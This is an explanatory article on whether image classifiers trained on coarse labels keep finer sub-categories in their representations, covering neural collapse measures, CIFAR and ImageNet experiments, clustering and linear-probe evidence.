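# Sub-category structure that image networks learn beyond their training labels

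## What a class label requires a network to learn

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Engineers train it on pictures that people have labelled, adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels. Those labels usually leave out much of what the pictures show. "Ship" covers sailboats and tankers, and "horse" covers a close-up of a head as well as a rider in a field. A *coarse label* is a training label that covers several visibly different kinds of image. A *sub-category*, which some papers call a "subclass", is a kind of image within one labelled class.

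Between 2020 and 2023, several groups found that trained classifiers often keep sub-categories apart internally, even though the training labels don't distinguish them. This seems to conflict with *neural collapse*, discovered in 2020, in which a network's internal descriptions of all the pictures in a class converge towards a single point during long training. The conflict is easiest to see by following one picture through a classifier.

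### From pixels to loss

Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes of 6,000 images each: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The automobile class includes sedans, SUVs and "things of that sort", the truck class includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. Krizhevsky does not mention vans or sports cars, but "things of that sort" presumably includes both.

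A training picture of a sports car enters the network as a list of 3,072 numbers, x, with one number for each pixel in each of three colours. Each layer turns the list it receives into a new list of numbers (activations), which is that layer's *representation* of the picture. The *last-layer representation*, written h(x) or just h, is the input to the final step. In ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, it has 512 entries. The final step is a linear classifier, which multiplies h by a matrix of weights W, with one row per class, and adds a list of constants b. The result, Wh + b, is a list of ten scores, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest score.

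Training also needs a measure of how wrong the scores are. The usual one is the *cross-entropy loss*, which converts the scores z = Wh + b into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the labelled class y:

loss = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k) )

Suppose the sports car scores 6 for automobile, 3 for truck and 0 for the other eight classes. Automobile then gets a probability of about 0.935, and the loss is about 0.067. Gradient descent changes the weights in every layer slightly to lower the loss, and the process repeats with more pictures.

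If a van gets the same ten scores from the same network, its loss is also 0.067, because its label is also "automobile". The formula doesn't include the type of vehicle, so giving the van and the sports car different representations does not directly lower the loss. It need not raise the loss either. The final layer reduces the 512 numbers in h to ten scores, so changes along some directions in h don't affect the scores, and two pictures can differ greatly along those directions and still score alike.

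One can write down exactly what is missing. If the labels did distinguish vans, the loss on a van would be

−log P(van) = −log P(automobile) − log P(van | automobile)

where the last term is the cost of failing to tell vans from other automobiles. Training on the label "automobile" keeps the first term on the right and drops the second.

A network may not always be able to solve the labelled task while ignoring sub-categories. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) grouped four CIFAR-10 classes into two in different ways and trained small networks on either the two coarse labels or the four original ones. When the task was to separate animals from vehicles, the extra labels never helped, since a network can use features such as wheels or paws without telling cats from dogs. When the task was to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, networks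 trained on the four labels did consistently better, since the task now required telling cats from dogs and trucks from cars. Real CIFAR-10 classes probably fall between these two cases. To avoid labelling a tall van as a truck, a network may well need features particular to vans, and those features could also separate vans from sports cars.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks across three architectures and seven image datasets, and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on their training images. On CIFAR-10, they made 350 passes through the data. In this late phase, the loss still falls because the network can always make a correct answer more confident, and the last-layer representations keep changing. The representations settle into a simple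 arrangement, which Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse and described by four properties, two of which concern where the representations lie.

NC1 is the shrinking of each class towards its own mean. Its measure is

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

where C is the number of classes. The within-class covariance Σ_W records how far, and in which directions, pictures scatter around the mean representation of their own class. The between-class covariance Σ_B records how the class means scatter around the mean of all pictures. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for dividing by Σ_B, and Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. NC1 is therefore a ratio of scatter within classes to distance between them, and it goes to zero as each class contracts relative to the gaps.

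NC2 is the equal spacing of the class means. Measured from the overall mean, all the class means come to have the same length, and every pair of them forms the same angle, as wide as the number of classes permits. With ten classes the cosine of that angle is −1/9, so the angle is about 96 degrees. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, write the departure from this arrangement as

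NC2 = ‖ MMᵀ/‖MMᵀ‖ − (1/√(C−1)) (I − (1/C)11ᵀ) ‖

Here each row of M is one class mean minus the overall mean, I is the identity matrix, 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of zero means perfectly equal spacing: automobiles would lie as far from trucks as from frogs. (NC3 and NC4 add that the rows of W line up with the class means, and that the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.)

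If NC1 were complete, with every automobile at exactly the same point, no sub-category could survive in h. Any later calculation on h would receive the same input for a van as for a sports car, so it would return the same output. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) quantify this loss in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. If a network were trained on CIFAR-10 with the ten original classes merged into two classes of five, and it collapsed completely on new pictures as well, each point would represent five original classes. No one could then recover the original ten from h with more than 20% accuracy.

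### How much collapse really happens

In practice, networks stop short of that limit, and a small NC1 is compatible with perfectly separable sub-categories. Suppose two classes have means at +1 and −1 on a single axis. Half of the automobiles are vans at 1.01 and half are sports cars at 0.99, and the other class is split in the same way. NC1 is then 0.00005, yet a threshold at 1 separates vans from sports cars perfectly. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks on four image datasets with a squared-error loss, and their lowest final average NC1 was 0.0013. On CIFAR-10, NC1 fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 at the end, while NC2 fell from 1.01 to 0.19. Even after this large contraction, there was far more scatter than in the two-class example.

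The formula also ignores some of the variation within classes. Ten class means can differ along at most nine directions, and the pseudo-inverse discards everything outside them. Vans and sports cars could stay far apart in some other direction without raising NC1. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports such an arrangement in a model trained differently, to match photographs of organisms to their taxonomic names. In that model, variation within a species persists in directions perpendicular to the differences between species. Some researchers avoid the problem by dividing the total scatter within classes by the total scatter between them, which counts every direction.

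After long training, some variation remains inside each class, and it is grouped by type of vehicle. This is puzzling, though not a contradiction. The loss has no term for sub-categories, so one might expect the remaining variation to be noise.

Later work has narrowed the claim that Papyan and colleagues made in 2020. Hui and colleagues confirmed collapse on training pictures in many settings, with exceptions such as VGG networks (an older convolutional design) on CIFAR-10, but did not find it on test pictures in any setting. Sub-categories among test pictures are therefore less surprising than sub-categories among training pictures.

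The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects neural collapse. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran more than 3,900 training runs and concluded that AdamW, a widely used optimizer, does not produce neural collapse, whereas plain stochastic gradient descent and the closely related Adam do. They trace the difference to how AdamW applies weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero. But in a ResNet trained on pictures of clothing, NC1 fell almost as much under AdamW as under gradient descent, by 97% against 99%. The difference was larger for NC2, which measures how far the class means are from equal spacing. It fell by 32% under AdamW and 63% under gradient descent. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the measures normally level off at small values above zero, so there is no strict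 test for whether a network has collapsed.

Ordinary training often stops too early, or uses too much data, for a network to come close to full collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 on two image datasets and two text datasets and found no strong evidence of collapse within the standard number of training steps. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports clear collapse on MNIST's handwritten digits but not in larger settings. It also notes that considerable within-class variation remained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, even in the 2020 experiments.

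Recent theory increasingly supports collapse as the end point of training. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that the best possible solutions for these architectures are approximately collapsed and get closer to full collapse as depth grows. A real training run may never reach those solutions. Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, get closer to actual training by showing that NC1 approximately holds wherever the loss and its gradient are both small, but only for a three-layer network. Both results establish only approximate collapse, so small, structured differences could remain within a class.

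### Four claims about sub-categories

To say that a network "has learned" vans could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

- Decodable: a linear classifier that an experimenter fits afterwards to the frozen representation (a *linear probe*) picks out vans among the automobiles much better than chance.
- Clustered: the vans form a group of their own in h, with few pictures in the gap around it, and a clustering algorithm finds the group without labels.
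- Repeatable: a second network, with a different *seed* (the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data), groups the same vans together.
- Used: if an experimenter removes the difference between vans and sports cars from h, the network's scores change.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next. If automobiles vary smoothly from low to tall, a probe could read off their height even though they form no clusters. A cluster might be an accident of one training run, and even one that appears in every run could lie where W has no effect, so the network's answers would be the same without it.

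### Created by training or left over from the pixels

For all four, a further question is whether training made a distinction easier to find or only preserved one that was easy to find from the start. The network computes h from the pixels by a fixed calculation, so h cannot contain any information about the type of vehicle that was not already in the pixels. A person can see in the original picture that it shows a van. But training can rearrange this information so that a linear probe or a clustering algorithm easily finds a distinction that was hard to find among thousands of pixel values.

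Telling these apart requires a baseline: the same probe or clustering run on the raw pixels and on the same network with its random starting weights. For CIFAR-10's ten labelled classes, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found that NC1 fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 after, a factor of more than 600. This shows that training produced the tight grouping by class. The same comparison for vans among automobiles would show whether training also groups images by kinds that have no label.

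Yang and colleagues offer two indirect clues from networks they trained on merged CIFAR-10 classes. First, pictures of the same original class grouped together early in training, before the grouping by merged labels appeared. That order is consistent with training creating the finer groups, but it does not show how much of this grouping a random network would already have. Second, the finer groups appeared in ResNet and DenseNet, two convolutional designs, but not in VGG. All three received the same pixels and labels, so structure in the pixels cannot fully explain the finer groups.

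## Vehicle types, poses and colours inside the CIFAR-10 classes

CIFAR-10 has no labels finer than its ten classes, so someone has to look at the pictures to find sub-categories. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2022), in *Unsupervised visualization of image datasets using contrastive learning*, trained a ResNet-18 without labels to place all 60,000 pictures on a flat map, then inspected the groups on the map and noted what their pictures had in common. The map is evidence of the finer structure in the pictures, but it doesn't show how much of that structure a classifier trained on the ten labels would keep.

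### A map made without labels

Comparing pictures pixel by pixel works badly for this purpose, because two photographs of the same boat can differ in nearly every pixel if the boat is further left in one. A vote among the pictures with the most similar pixels correctly predicts a CIFAR-10 picture's class only 33% of the time.

The method that Böhm and colleagues developed, t-SimCNE, gets a better notion of closeness from altered copies. Each of the 1,024 pictures in a batch yields two copies, randomly cropped, flipped and otherwise changed, and the network gives each copy a point on the plane. Two points at distance d have similarity s = 1/(1 + d²), which is 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For copy i, whose partner is copy j, the loss is

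loss = −log( s(i, j) / Σ_{k≠i} s(i, k) )

where the sum runs over every other copy in the batch, including the partner. In words, the loss is low when a copy lies close to its partner and far from everything else. Suppose the partner is at distance 1 and there is only one other copy, at distance 3. The similarities are 0.5 and 0.1, and the loss is 0.18. It falls to 0.10 if the partner moves to the same point, or to 0.04 if the partner stays put and the other copy moves out to distance 7.

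The loss treats two different sailboats like any other pair of different images, so it falls if they move apart. They still end up as neighbours, presumably because to place two crops of one sailboat at nearly the same point, the network has to respond to something the crops share, such as a sail against the sky, and other sailboats have that too.

Training the network directly with two outputs gave poor maps, so Böhm and colleagues first trained it with 128 outputs, then replaced its last layer with a two-output layer and continued training. On the finished map, a vote among the 15 nearest neighbours gives the right class for 89% of test pictures. Repeat runs produced similar maps.

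### What the groups contain

Many of the ten classes break into several islands. Sailboats lie apart from the other ships. Birds form three islands: bird heads, small birds, and ratites (large running birds such as ostriches and emus). Horse heads and horses with riders each form their own group, and the remaining horses separate by colour.

The three main groups in the automobile class differ by colour rather than vehicle type: metallic cars, more colourful cars, and mostly bright red cars. The red cars lie next to a group of bright red fire engines from the truck class. Parts of the cat and dog classes also merge by colour, forming regions of black animals and of black-and-white ones. A few birds in flight appear among the airborne planes, since both are small shapes against the sky.

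Böhm and colleagues named these groups by eye and did not measure what share of the sailboats falls inside the sailboat group, so the map is better evidence that such groups exist than of where their boundaries lie. CIFAR-100, a companion dataset, allows a partial check because its 20 broad classes come with 100 finer labels. On a map that t-SimCNE produced without either set of labels, the flowers separated clearly into orchids, sunflowers, roses, tulips and poppies, but boys, girls, men, women and babies were mixed together. Flatfish also landed among the people, because those photographs often show fishermen holding their catch. Overall, the neighbour vote recovered 68% of the broad labels and 51% of the finer ones. Pictures may therefore group by something nobody thought to label, such as a fisherman in the frame, even when they do not group by a familiar distinction such as that between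 men and women.

One group of automobiles, which forms a dense stripe on the map, is an artefact. Böhm and colleagues found that it contains 163 almost identical pictures, all slight variations on three photographs of cars, one each from the front, rear and side. An earlier search for duplicates had found only 55 in the automobile class. Almost any network, however it was trained, will give near-copies nearly the same representation, so they can form a tight cluster in every run without being a sub-category in any useful sense. There are also enough of them, 163 out of 6,000 pictures, for a clustering algorithm to return them as a group.

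### The same pictures after training on labels

For comparison, Böhm and colleagues trained a second ResNet-18 on the ten labels with the cross-entropy loss. After 100 passes through the training pictures, it classified 92.8% of test pictures correctly. They mapped its last-layer representations with t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. This time they saw little structure within the classes.

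That is evidence against the idea that an ordinary classifier separates sailboats from other ships. Neural collapse alone would not explain it, because t-SNE adjusts its scale to the local spacing of the points and can still show separate groups inside a small, tight class.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the two maps use different drawing methods. Böhm and colleagues also applied t-SNE to a network trained with SimCLR, the older label-free method that t-SimCNE builds on, and the finer groups were again less noticeable than on the t-SimCNE map. Some of the contrast therefore comes from t-SNE rather than from the labels.

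t-SNE also works from distances across all 512 entries of h. Suppose sailboats and tankers differed clearly along three directions but scattered at random along hundreds of others. The random scatter would largely decide which pictures were neighbours, and the map could look featureless even though a linear probe separated the two kinds easily. What Böhm and colleagues observed is weak evidence against clusters, and it says very little about whether the information can be decoded.

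The finer groups that Yang and colleagues saw in label-trained ResNets were whole CIFAR-10 classes. A cat probably differs more from a truck than a sailboat does from a tanker, since those are both in the ship class.

### Types and gradients

Sailboats and tankers are distinct types, in that few ships are halfway between them. Pose varies continuously, since a car can face any direction.

Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2015), in *Digging Deep into the layers of CNNs*, studied pose with photographs of tabletop objects on a turntable. An object's appearance changes gradually as it turns and returns to the first view after a full turn, so its views trace a closed loop in pixel space and, potentially, in each layer of a network. The network could classify the objects by moving the loops of different objects apart while leaving each loop intact, or by shrinking each loop to a point. Either would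 let a linear classifier separate the categories, but only the first preserves pose information. Complete neural collapse would shrink all the loops in a class to the same point.

Bakry and colleagues examined AlexNet, an eight-layer network that had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes without any pose labels. They kept 34 of the 51 categories in their collection, excluding objects such as plain balls that look alike from every view. They could still estimate pose with about 63% accuracy from the two fully connected layers before the output layer, so these layers evidently still represented different views of an object differently.

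On such a loop, pose can be decodable without forming clusters. Suppose the representation of a car seen from angle θ is

h(θ) = μ + r (u cos θ + v sin θ)

where μ is the average over all angles, r is the radius of the loop, and u and v are perpendicular directions of length one. A linear readout along u gives cos θ and another along v gives sin θ, and together they fix the angle exactly. Yet if the views are evenly spaced, the loop has no gap anywhere. An algorithm told to find four groups would still cut it into four arcs, and the cuts could fall at any angle.

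Photographs from the web don't cover viewing angles as evenly as photographs taken on a turntable. People tend to photograph cars from the side or from a front corner, and if few pictures fall between those angles, a smooth loop of poses can look like two types. The horse groups in CIFAR-10 differ in more than pose, since a rider is either present or absent and a close-up of a head leaves out the rest of the animal. The ships are a better example of a gradient. Within the main ship group on the t-SimCNE map, pictures taken from the air and at sea level differ systematically in position, but Böhm and colleagues describe no gap between them.

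Research on monkeys gives further reason to doubt that learning categories must erase pose. One experiment decoded an object's position, size and rotation from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys without task training. This area is a late stage of the visual pathway and supports object recognition. The experiment also included an artificial network trained only to categorise photographs, and these properties were best decoded from its top hidden layer. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, a later study of the same area, reports that object training made vertical position about 20% easier to decode. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* describes units in the top layers of deep networks that still respond to orientation, a property usually associated with early vision. This evidence concerns whether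 such properties can be decoded, not whether images cluster by them.

### Sleeping and standing cats

A newer test seems at first to contradict these findings. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared sleeping and standing cats in ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's labels. They took the last-layer representations of a set of sleeping cats, averaged them, and rescaled the average so that its entries summed to one. This gave a typical pattern of activation, Q. They rescaled each new picture in the same way to get a pattern P, and measured its departure from the typical one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

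D = Σ_k P(k) log( P(k) / Q(k) )

Ponde and colleagues added a tiny constant to Q to avoid dividing by zero. D is zero when the two patterns match and grows as they diverge. In both networks, D had almost the same distribution for standing cats as for sleeping cats left out of the average. Ponde and colleagues conclude that the representation of the class largely absorbs differences in pose, at least by this measure.

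That qualification matters because D reduces 2,048 numbers to one, so two groups can be equally far from Q in different directions. Suppose a layer has four units. Half the sleeping cats give the pattern (0.35, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25) and half give (0.15, 0.35, 0.25, 0.25), so their average is 0.25 on every unit. Every standing cat gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.35, 0.15). All of these pictures have the same divergence from the average, about 0.041, yet the third unit alone separates standing cats from sleeping ones perfectly. So pose can be fully decodable, and even clustered, when the distributions of D are identical. The experiment establishes only that, by this measure, standing cats are about as close to the average sleeping cat as other sleeping cats are.

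The same measure, D, did detect variation within the street category. Turkish street pictures diverged more from an average Indian street than other Indian pictures did. But the Turkish and Indian pictures came from separate collections, while all the cat pictures came from one, so differences in camera or framing may have contributed to the street result. ImageNet also divides cats by breed, so "cat" was never a single training label for these networks. Ponde and colleagues used only 100 to 200 pictures per category and call their findings indicative.

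### ImageNet classes with several groups, and with one

Some classes might have no sub-categories, even if a classifier discarded no information. In *SubFlow*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for groups within each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They were working on a different problem, which is that fast image generators tend to produce the most common kind of picture in a class and neglect the rarer kinds. They clustered representations from DINOv3, a large vision model trained without class labels, using an algorithm that looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones. They then ranked the classes by a score that combined the number of groups, their separation and their stability.

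The 15 top-ranked classes each split into two to four well-separated groups that differed in features such as subspecies, pose or background. The 15 lowest-ranked classes each formed one compact group. Lin and colleagues give no exact count for the rest, but they report that "a substantial fraction" of all classes have two or more stable groups and that many others have only one. Like the t-SimCNE map, this survey describes the pictures, not what a label-trained classifier keeps. If a classifier shows no sub-categories in a compact class, the pictures may have had few to begin with.

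Lin and colleagues also tested whether the groups were informative. They divided every class into five with k-means, an algorithm that returns whatever number of groups is requested, and gave an image generator the group number along with the class label. Recall, which estimates how much of the range of real pictures the generated ones cover, rose from 43.5% to 46.5%. Random groups gave 43.9%, so the gain came from what the groups contained, not from the extra labels. Groups from an algorithm that looks for dense regions gave only 44.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute that shortfall to uneven group sizes and to pictures the algorithm left unassigned. It could also arise if much of the variation within classes is gradual, because k-means can usefully divide a gradient that has no gaps.

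By contrast, random groups helped in an earlier experiment that did start from a label-trained network. Girard, Tamaazousti and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Finer-class Networks for Universal Representations*, ran k-means on such a network's representations within each ImageNet class, then trained a second network to predict the resulting finer classes. The second network's representations were more useful for other tasks, such as recognising birds, food or aircraft. Splitting each class at random helped almost as much, so most of the improvement is not evidence that the first network had separated real sub-categories.

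The k-means groups were also very uneven in size. Algorithms that set the number of groups automatically tended to return many small groups and a couple of very large ones. That pattern looks more like one large group with outliers than several distinct types.

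## Experiments that merge known classes and look for them again

When a dataset has no labels finer than its classes, researchers can merge several classes under one label, train a network on the merged labels, and test whether they can still recover the original classes from its representation. The original labels are then *withheld labels*, which the experimenter knows but does not give to the network in training.

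If the representation reveals only the merged class, as in Hui and colleagues' example of complete collapse, a guess among its original classes is right 50% of the time with two equally common classes, or 20% with five. Accuracy well above chance comes from information that the training labels left out.

How well the results apply to natural coarse labels depends on which classes are merged. A label that covers crabs and lobsters is a fair imitation of a natural class, unlike one that covers deer and trucks, and the two kinds of merger give quite different results.

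### Training on 127 broad ImageNet classes

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) ran an early version of the experiment in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?* ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, so the researchers could move up the hierarchy to merge them into 127 broader classes. They trained AlexNet on those 127 labels, then checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in the layer before the output belonged to the same original class. For example, the neighbours of a macaque could be other macaques or monkeys of any kind.

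Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for an AlexNet trained on all 1,000 labels. The test covered the 935 ImageNet classes that had been merged into broader ones. It left out the other 65, which stayed unmerged and were therefore among the 127 training labels.

In *Grafit*, Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues later used the same 127 classes with ResNet-50, a more modern network, and found a larger gap. A neighbour vote over all 1,000 fine classes correctly classified 54.7% of test pictures after training on the coarse labels and 78.0% after training on the fine ones. The 54.7% is still far above the 12.7% expected from identifying the coarse class correctly every time and guessing at random among its fine classes.

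Touvron and colleagues also trained a network on the 20 broad labels of CIFAR-100 and tested it on the 100 finer ones. The neighbour vote was right 71.8% of the time, where knowing only the broad class would give 20%. An earlier group had reported 54.2% on the same kind of test, and Touvron and colleagues credit the improvement to a stronger training procedure. So the amount of fine information a network keeps depends on more than the labels and the pictures.

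Training on coarse labels does seem to lose some of that information, or at least make it harder to reach. *Grafit* mainly presents a method that also trains the network to match altered copies of the same picture, much as label-free methods do. With that addition, accuracy on the fine ImageNet classes rose to 69.1%, still without any fine labels in training.

These neighbour votes are evidence that the fine classes can be decoded, not that they form clusters.

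### Five merged pairs

Yang and colleagues looked for clusters in networks that had already undergone neural collapse. Their main dataset, Coarse CIFAR-10, merges the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs. The original classes are numbered from 0 to 9, and the merged label is the remainder after dividing that number by five. This pairs airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. Four of the five pairs combine an animal with a vehicle. The order of the classes has no special meaning, so the rule works much like random pairing, and a version with truly random pairs gave similar results.

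They trained ResNet-18 on the five labels with every combination of three starting learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) and three strengths of weight decay (0.005, 0.0005 and 0.00005). The learning rate sets how far gradient descent moves at each step. With the highest learning rate and the strongest weight decay, the network failed to fit its training pictures well. Of the other eight runs, six ended with no training errors and two with errors on fewer than 0.5% of the training pictures. The main results come from a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005.

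In that run, NC1 and NC2 fell in the usual way when computed over the five merged classes, so by the standard measures the network's representations had collapsed to five points. If the collapse were complete, a deer and a truck would have the same representation.

### Distances between the original classes

To see whether they did, Yang and colleagues computed the average squared distance between the pictures of every two original classes:

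D(i, j) = (1 / (n_i n_j)) Σ_u Σ_v ‖ h_u⁽ⁱ⁾ − h_v⁽ʲ⁾ ‖²

Here h_u⁽ⁱ⁾ is the last-layer representation of picture u in original class i, and n_i is the number of pictures in that class. The result is a ten-by-ten table, drawn as a heat map in which dark cells mark small distances.

If the representation depended only on how the pictures look, pictures from the same original class would be close to each other and far from the rest, and the map would have one dark line along the diagonal. If it depended only on the labels, deer would be as close to trucks as to other deer. The map would then have three equally dark lines, one along the diagonal and one on each side of it where the merged classes meet.

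Yang and colleagues show the map after 20, 120, 240 and 350 passes through the training pictures. The diagonal darkens first. The two side lines appear later, as training on the labels brings the partner classes closer together. The diagonal is still clearly darker at the end, long after the last training error, so deer are close to trucks but closer to other deer.

A little algebra shows what that difference measures. Write μ_i for the mean representation of class i and v_i for the average squared distance of its pictures from that mean. Then

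D(i, j) = ‖μ_i − μ_j‖² + v_i + v_j

and on the diagonal, D(i, i) = 2v_i. If the line for merged partners is paler than the diagonal, the partners' means are in different places. That still leaves open whether there is a gap between them. Suppose v is 1 for both deer and trucks and their means are a distance of 1 apart, so that D is 2 within each class and 3 between them. If all the scatter lies along the line joining the two means, the classes overlap heavily. If it spreads evenly over 512 directions, the standard deviation along that line is only about 0.04, and the means are more than 22 standard deviations apart. The heat map would be identical in both cases.

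Plots of the representations point towards the second case. Yang and colleagues mapped each merged class separately with t-SNE and coloured the pictures by their original class. Each merged class split into two well-separated groups that matched the original classes. A plot of all the training pictures together showed only the five large clusters, because the splits within merged classes are small compared with the distances between them.

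To test whether the remaining structure would disappear with more training, they continued to 1,000 passes, nearly three times the usual length. The withheld classes were still visible in the heat map and in the t-SNE plot they published for one of the merged classes. They limit their conclusion to "a normal training budget", which seems right, since a slow decline could still end in full collapse.

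### Cluster-and-Linear-Probe

Yang and colleagues then measured how well the original classes could be rebuilt without the original labels. They call the procedure Cluster-and-Linear-Probe, and it has four steps:

1. Use t-SNE to reduce the last-layer representations of the training pictures to two coordinates each.
2. Within each merged class, run k-means on those coordinates with k = 2. This gives ten clusters in all, which serve as reconstructed labels.
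3. Train a linear probe to predict the reconstructed labels. The input to the probe is the full representation h, not the two t-SNE coordinates.
4. Run the probe on the original test set. Try every way of matching clusters to class names, and report the highest accuracy.

The result was over 93%, about as good as both a linear probe trained on the true labels and a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. A representation that distinguished only the five merged classes would have given 50%.

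The procedure uses some information beyond the five labels, including the true test labels, which are used to choose the matching in the last step. This choice can hardly explain the result. If the clusters were unrelated to the original classes, picking the better of the two possible matchings in each merged class would raise the score only from 50% to about 51%.

Knowing that every merged class contains two groups helps more, because k-means needs the number of groups as an input. Nobody knows the right number for birds or automobiles. The hidden classes are also equally common, with 5,000 training pictures each, and k-means works best on groups of similar size. A rare group, such as ostriches among the birds, would be harder to find.

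Another concern is that t-SNE can split a smooth cloud of points into separate clusters. In this experiment the withheld labels provide a check, because clusters created by t-SNE alone would not match the deer and truck labels. An experimenter who applies the same steps to a natural class has no withheld labels to compare the clusters against.

Raw pixel distances don't explain the two groups, because Böhm and colleagues found that they match pictures to classes too poorly to produce anything close to 93%. The other baseline, an untrained ResNet-18, is missing, since the earliest heat map comes from 20 passes into training.

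It also matters that the five merged labels still require the network to separate 40 of the 45 pairs of classes, such as deer from horses and trucks from automobiles. Deer and trucks, which share a label, have so little in common that a network can hardly learn a single feature for "deer or truck". It presumably learns separate features for each and connects both to the same label. Pirovano and colleagues similarly argue that the extra loss term for errors inside a coarse class adds little difficulty if the boundaries that solve the coarse task largely coincide with those that solve the fine task. In Coarse CIFAR-10, the two sets of boundaries are nearly the same.

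### Natural and random groupings

CIFAR-100 is a harder test because each of its 20 official broad classes groups related things. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on those 20 labels, withholding the labels of the five narrower classes within each, and again mapped the representations with t-SNE.

The clusters were less clear this time. In the broad class "vehicles 1", bicycles and motorcycles were mixed but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the non-insect invertebrates, crabs mixed with lobsters, while the other three kinds were more distinct. The withheld classes separated much better when the 100 classes were merged at random into 20 groups of five.

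Yang and colleagues conclude that the fine structure depends on semantic similarity, and note that the network's notion of similarity agrees well with people's. But visual similarity would explain the same plots. A motorcycle looks like a bicycle, and a lobster looks like a crab, so these examples don't show whether the structure depends on meaning or appearance.

Another difficulty with the comparison is that random merging changes two things at once. It makes the hidden classes less alike, and it also makes the labelled task require finer features. Either change could sharpen the clusters. With either grouping, the network does not have to tell apart 200 of the 4,950 possible pairs of classes. Under the official labels, those 200 include many of the hardest pairs. Random merging puts any given pair, such as bicycles and motorcycles, in the same group only about 4% of the time. Otherwise,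 the network has to tell the two apart to predict the training labels.

Yang and colleagues ran a simulation that comes closer to isolating similarity. They drew artificial data from eight clusters of 500 points, merged the clusters in pairs, and trained a small two-layer network on the merged labels. Half of the merged classes contained two clusters with centres placed near each other, and the other half contained unrelated clusters, all within a single task. They measured the structure by a ratio:

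MSDR = (average D between different sub-categories of one merged class) / (average D within a sub-category)

A value near 1 means no fine structure. The ratio depended on how far apart the paired centres were, and the two clusters had to be sufficiently different before the representation separated them. In simulations where all the centres were independent, the ratio also rose with the number of inputs and the number of hidden units, while weight decay made no difference. (They also prove, for a simplified network and data of this kind, that gradient descent can separate clusters that share a label.)

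The network may still have encoded the difference between bicycles and motorcycles, even though they were mixed together. Touvron and colleagues trained on the same 20 official CIFAR-100 labels, though with a larger network and a different training procedure, and a neighbour vote then identified the fine class correctly 71.8% of the time. It couldn't be right that often if the five classes under each label were thoroughly mixed. Networks trained on natural coarse labels therefore seem to keep much of the fine information in decodable form, even where it doesn't form clean clusters. Vans labelled as automobiles are probably more like bicycles labelled as vehicles than like deer merged into one class with trucks.

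### Splitting classes at random

Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They randomly gave each CIFAR-10 picture one of two labels for its class, which turned ten classes into twenty. Nothing visible distinguishes the two halves of the cat class, for example, so the network can fit these labels only by memorising each picture's label.

Early in training, the representations formed ten groups, not twenty. In the twenty-by-twenty heat map, each half of an original class was about as close to the other half as to itself. Later, training on the labels separated the halves, and the representations moved towards twenty clusters. At the end of training, the halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes, though less so than before.

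In both experiments, the structure of the pictures appears first and the structure of the labels later. In the late phase, the network groups different kinds of picture together if their labels were merged, and separates similar pictures that were randomly given different labels. Clusters therefore don't always correspond to kinds of picture, since the two halves of the cat class in the random-label experiment differ only in the label that the network had to memorise.

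### Settings, VGG and an earlier negative result

The withheld classes do not always stand out so clearly. Yang and colleagues report that some combinations of learning rate and weight decay gave stronger fine structure than others, and they leave a thorough study to later work. The nine runs test sensitivity to those settings, but not whether the same picture would end up in the same group if only the seed changed.

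DenseNet-121 gave results similar to ResNet-18's, but VGG-18 did not. In VGG-18's heat maps, the three dark lines appeared almost together and stayed nearly equal in darkness, even early in training, as if only the labels mattered. Yang and colleagues call this a counterexample and offer no explanation. It is also odd because Hui and colleagues had named VGG networks on CIFAR-10 as an exception to neural collapse.

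However, a heat map can fail to show classes that are still separable. Take the earlier example with scatter spread evenly over 512 directions, and shrink the squared distance between the means to 0.05. D is then 2 within a class and 2.05 between partners, a difference that few readers would notice in a heat map. The means would still be about five standard deviations apart, so a linear probe could separate the classes almost perfectly. The VGG result shows that the withheld classes do not dominate distances in the last layer. They might still be decodable there, and the result does not cover earlier layers.

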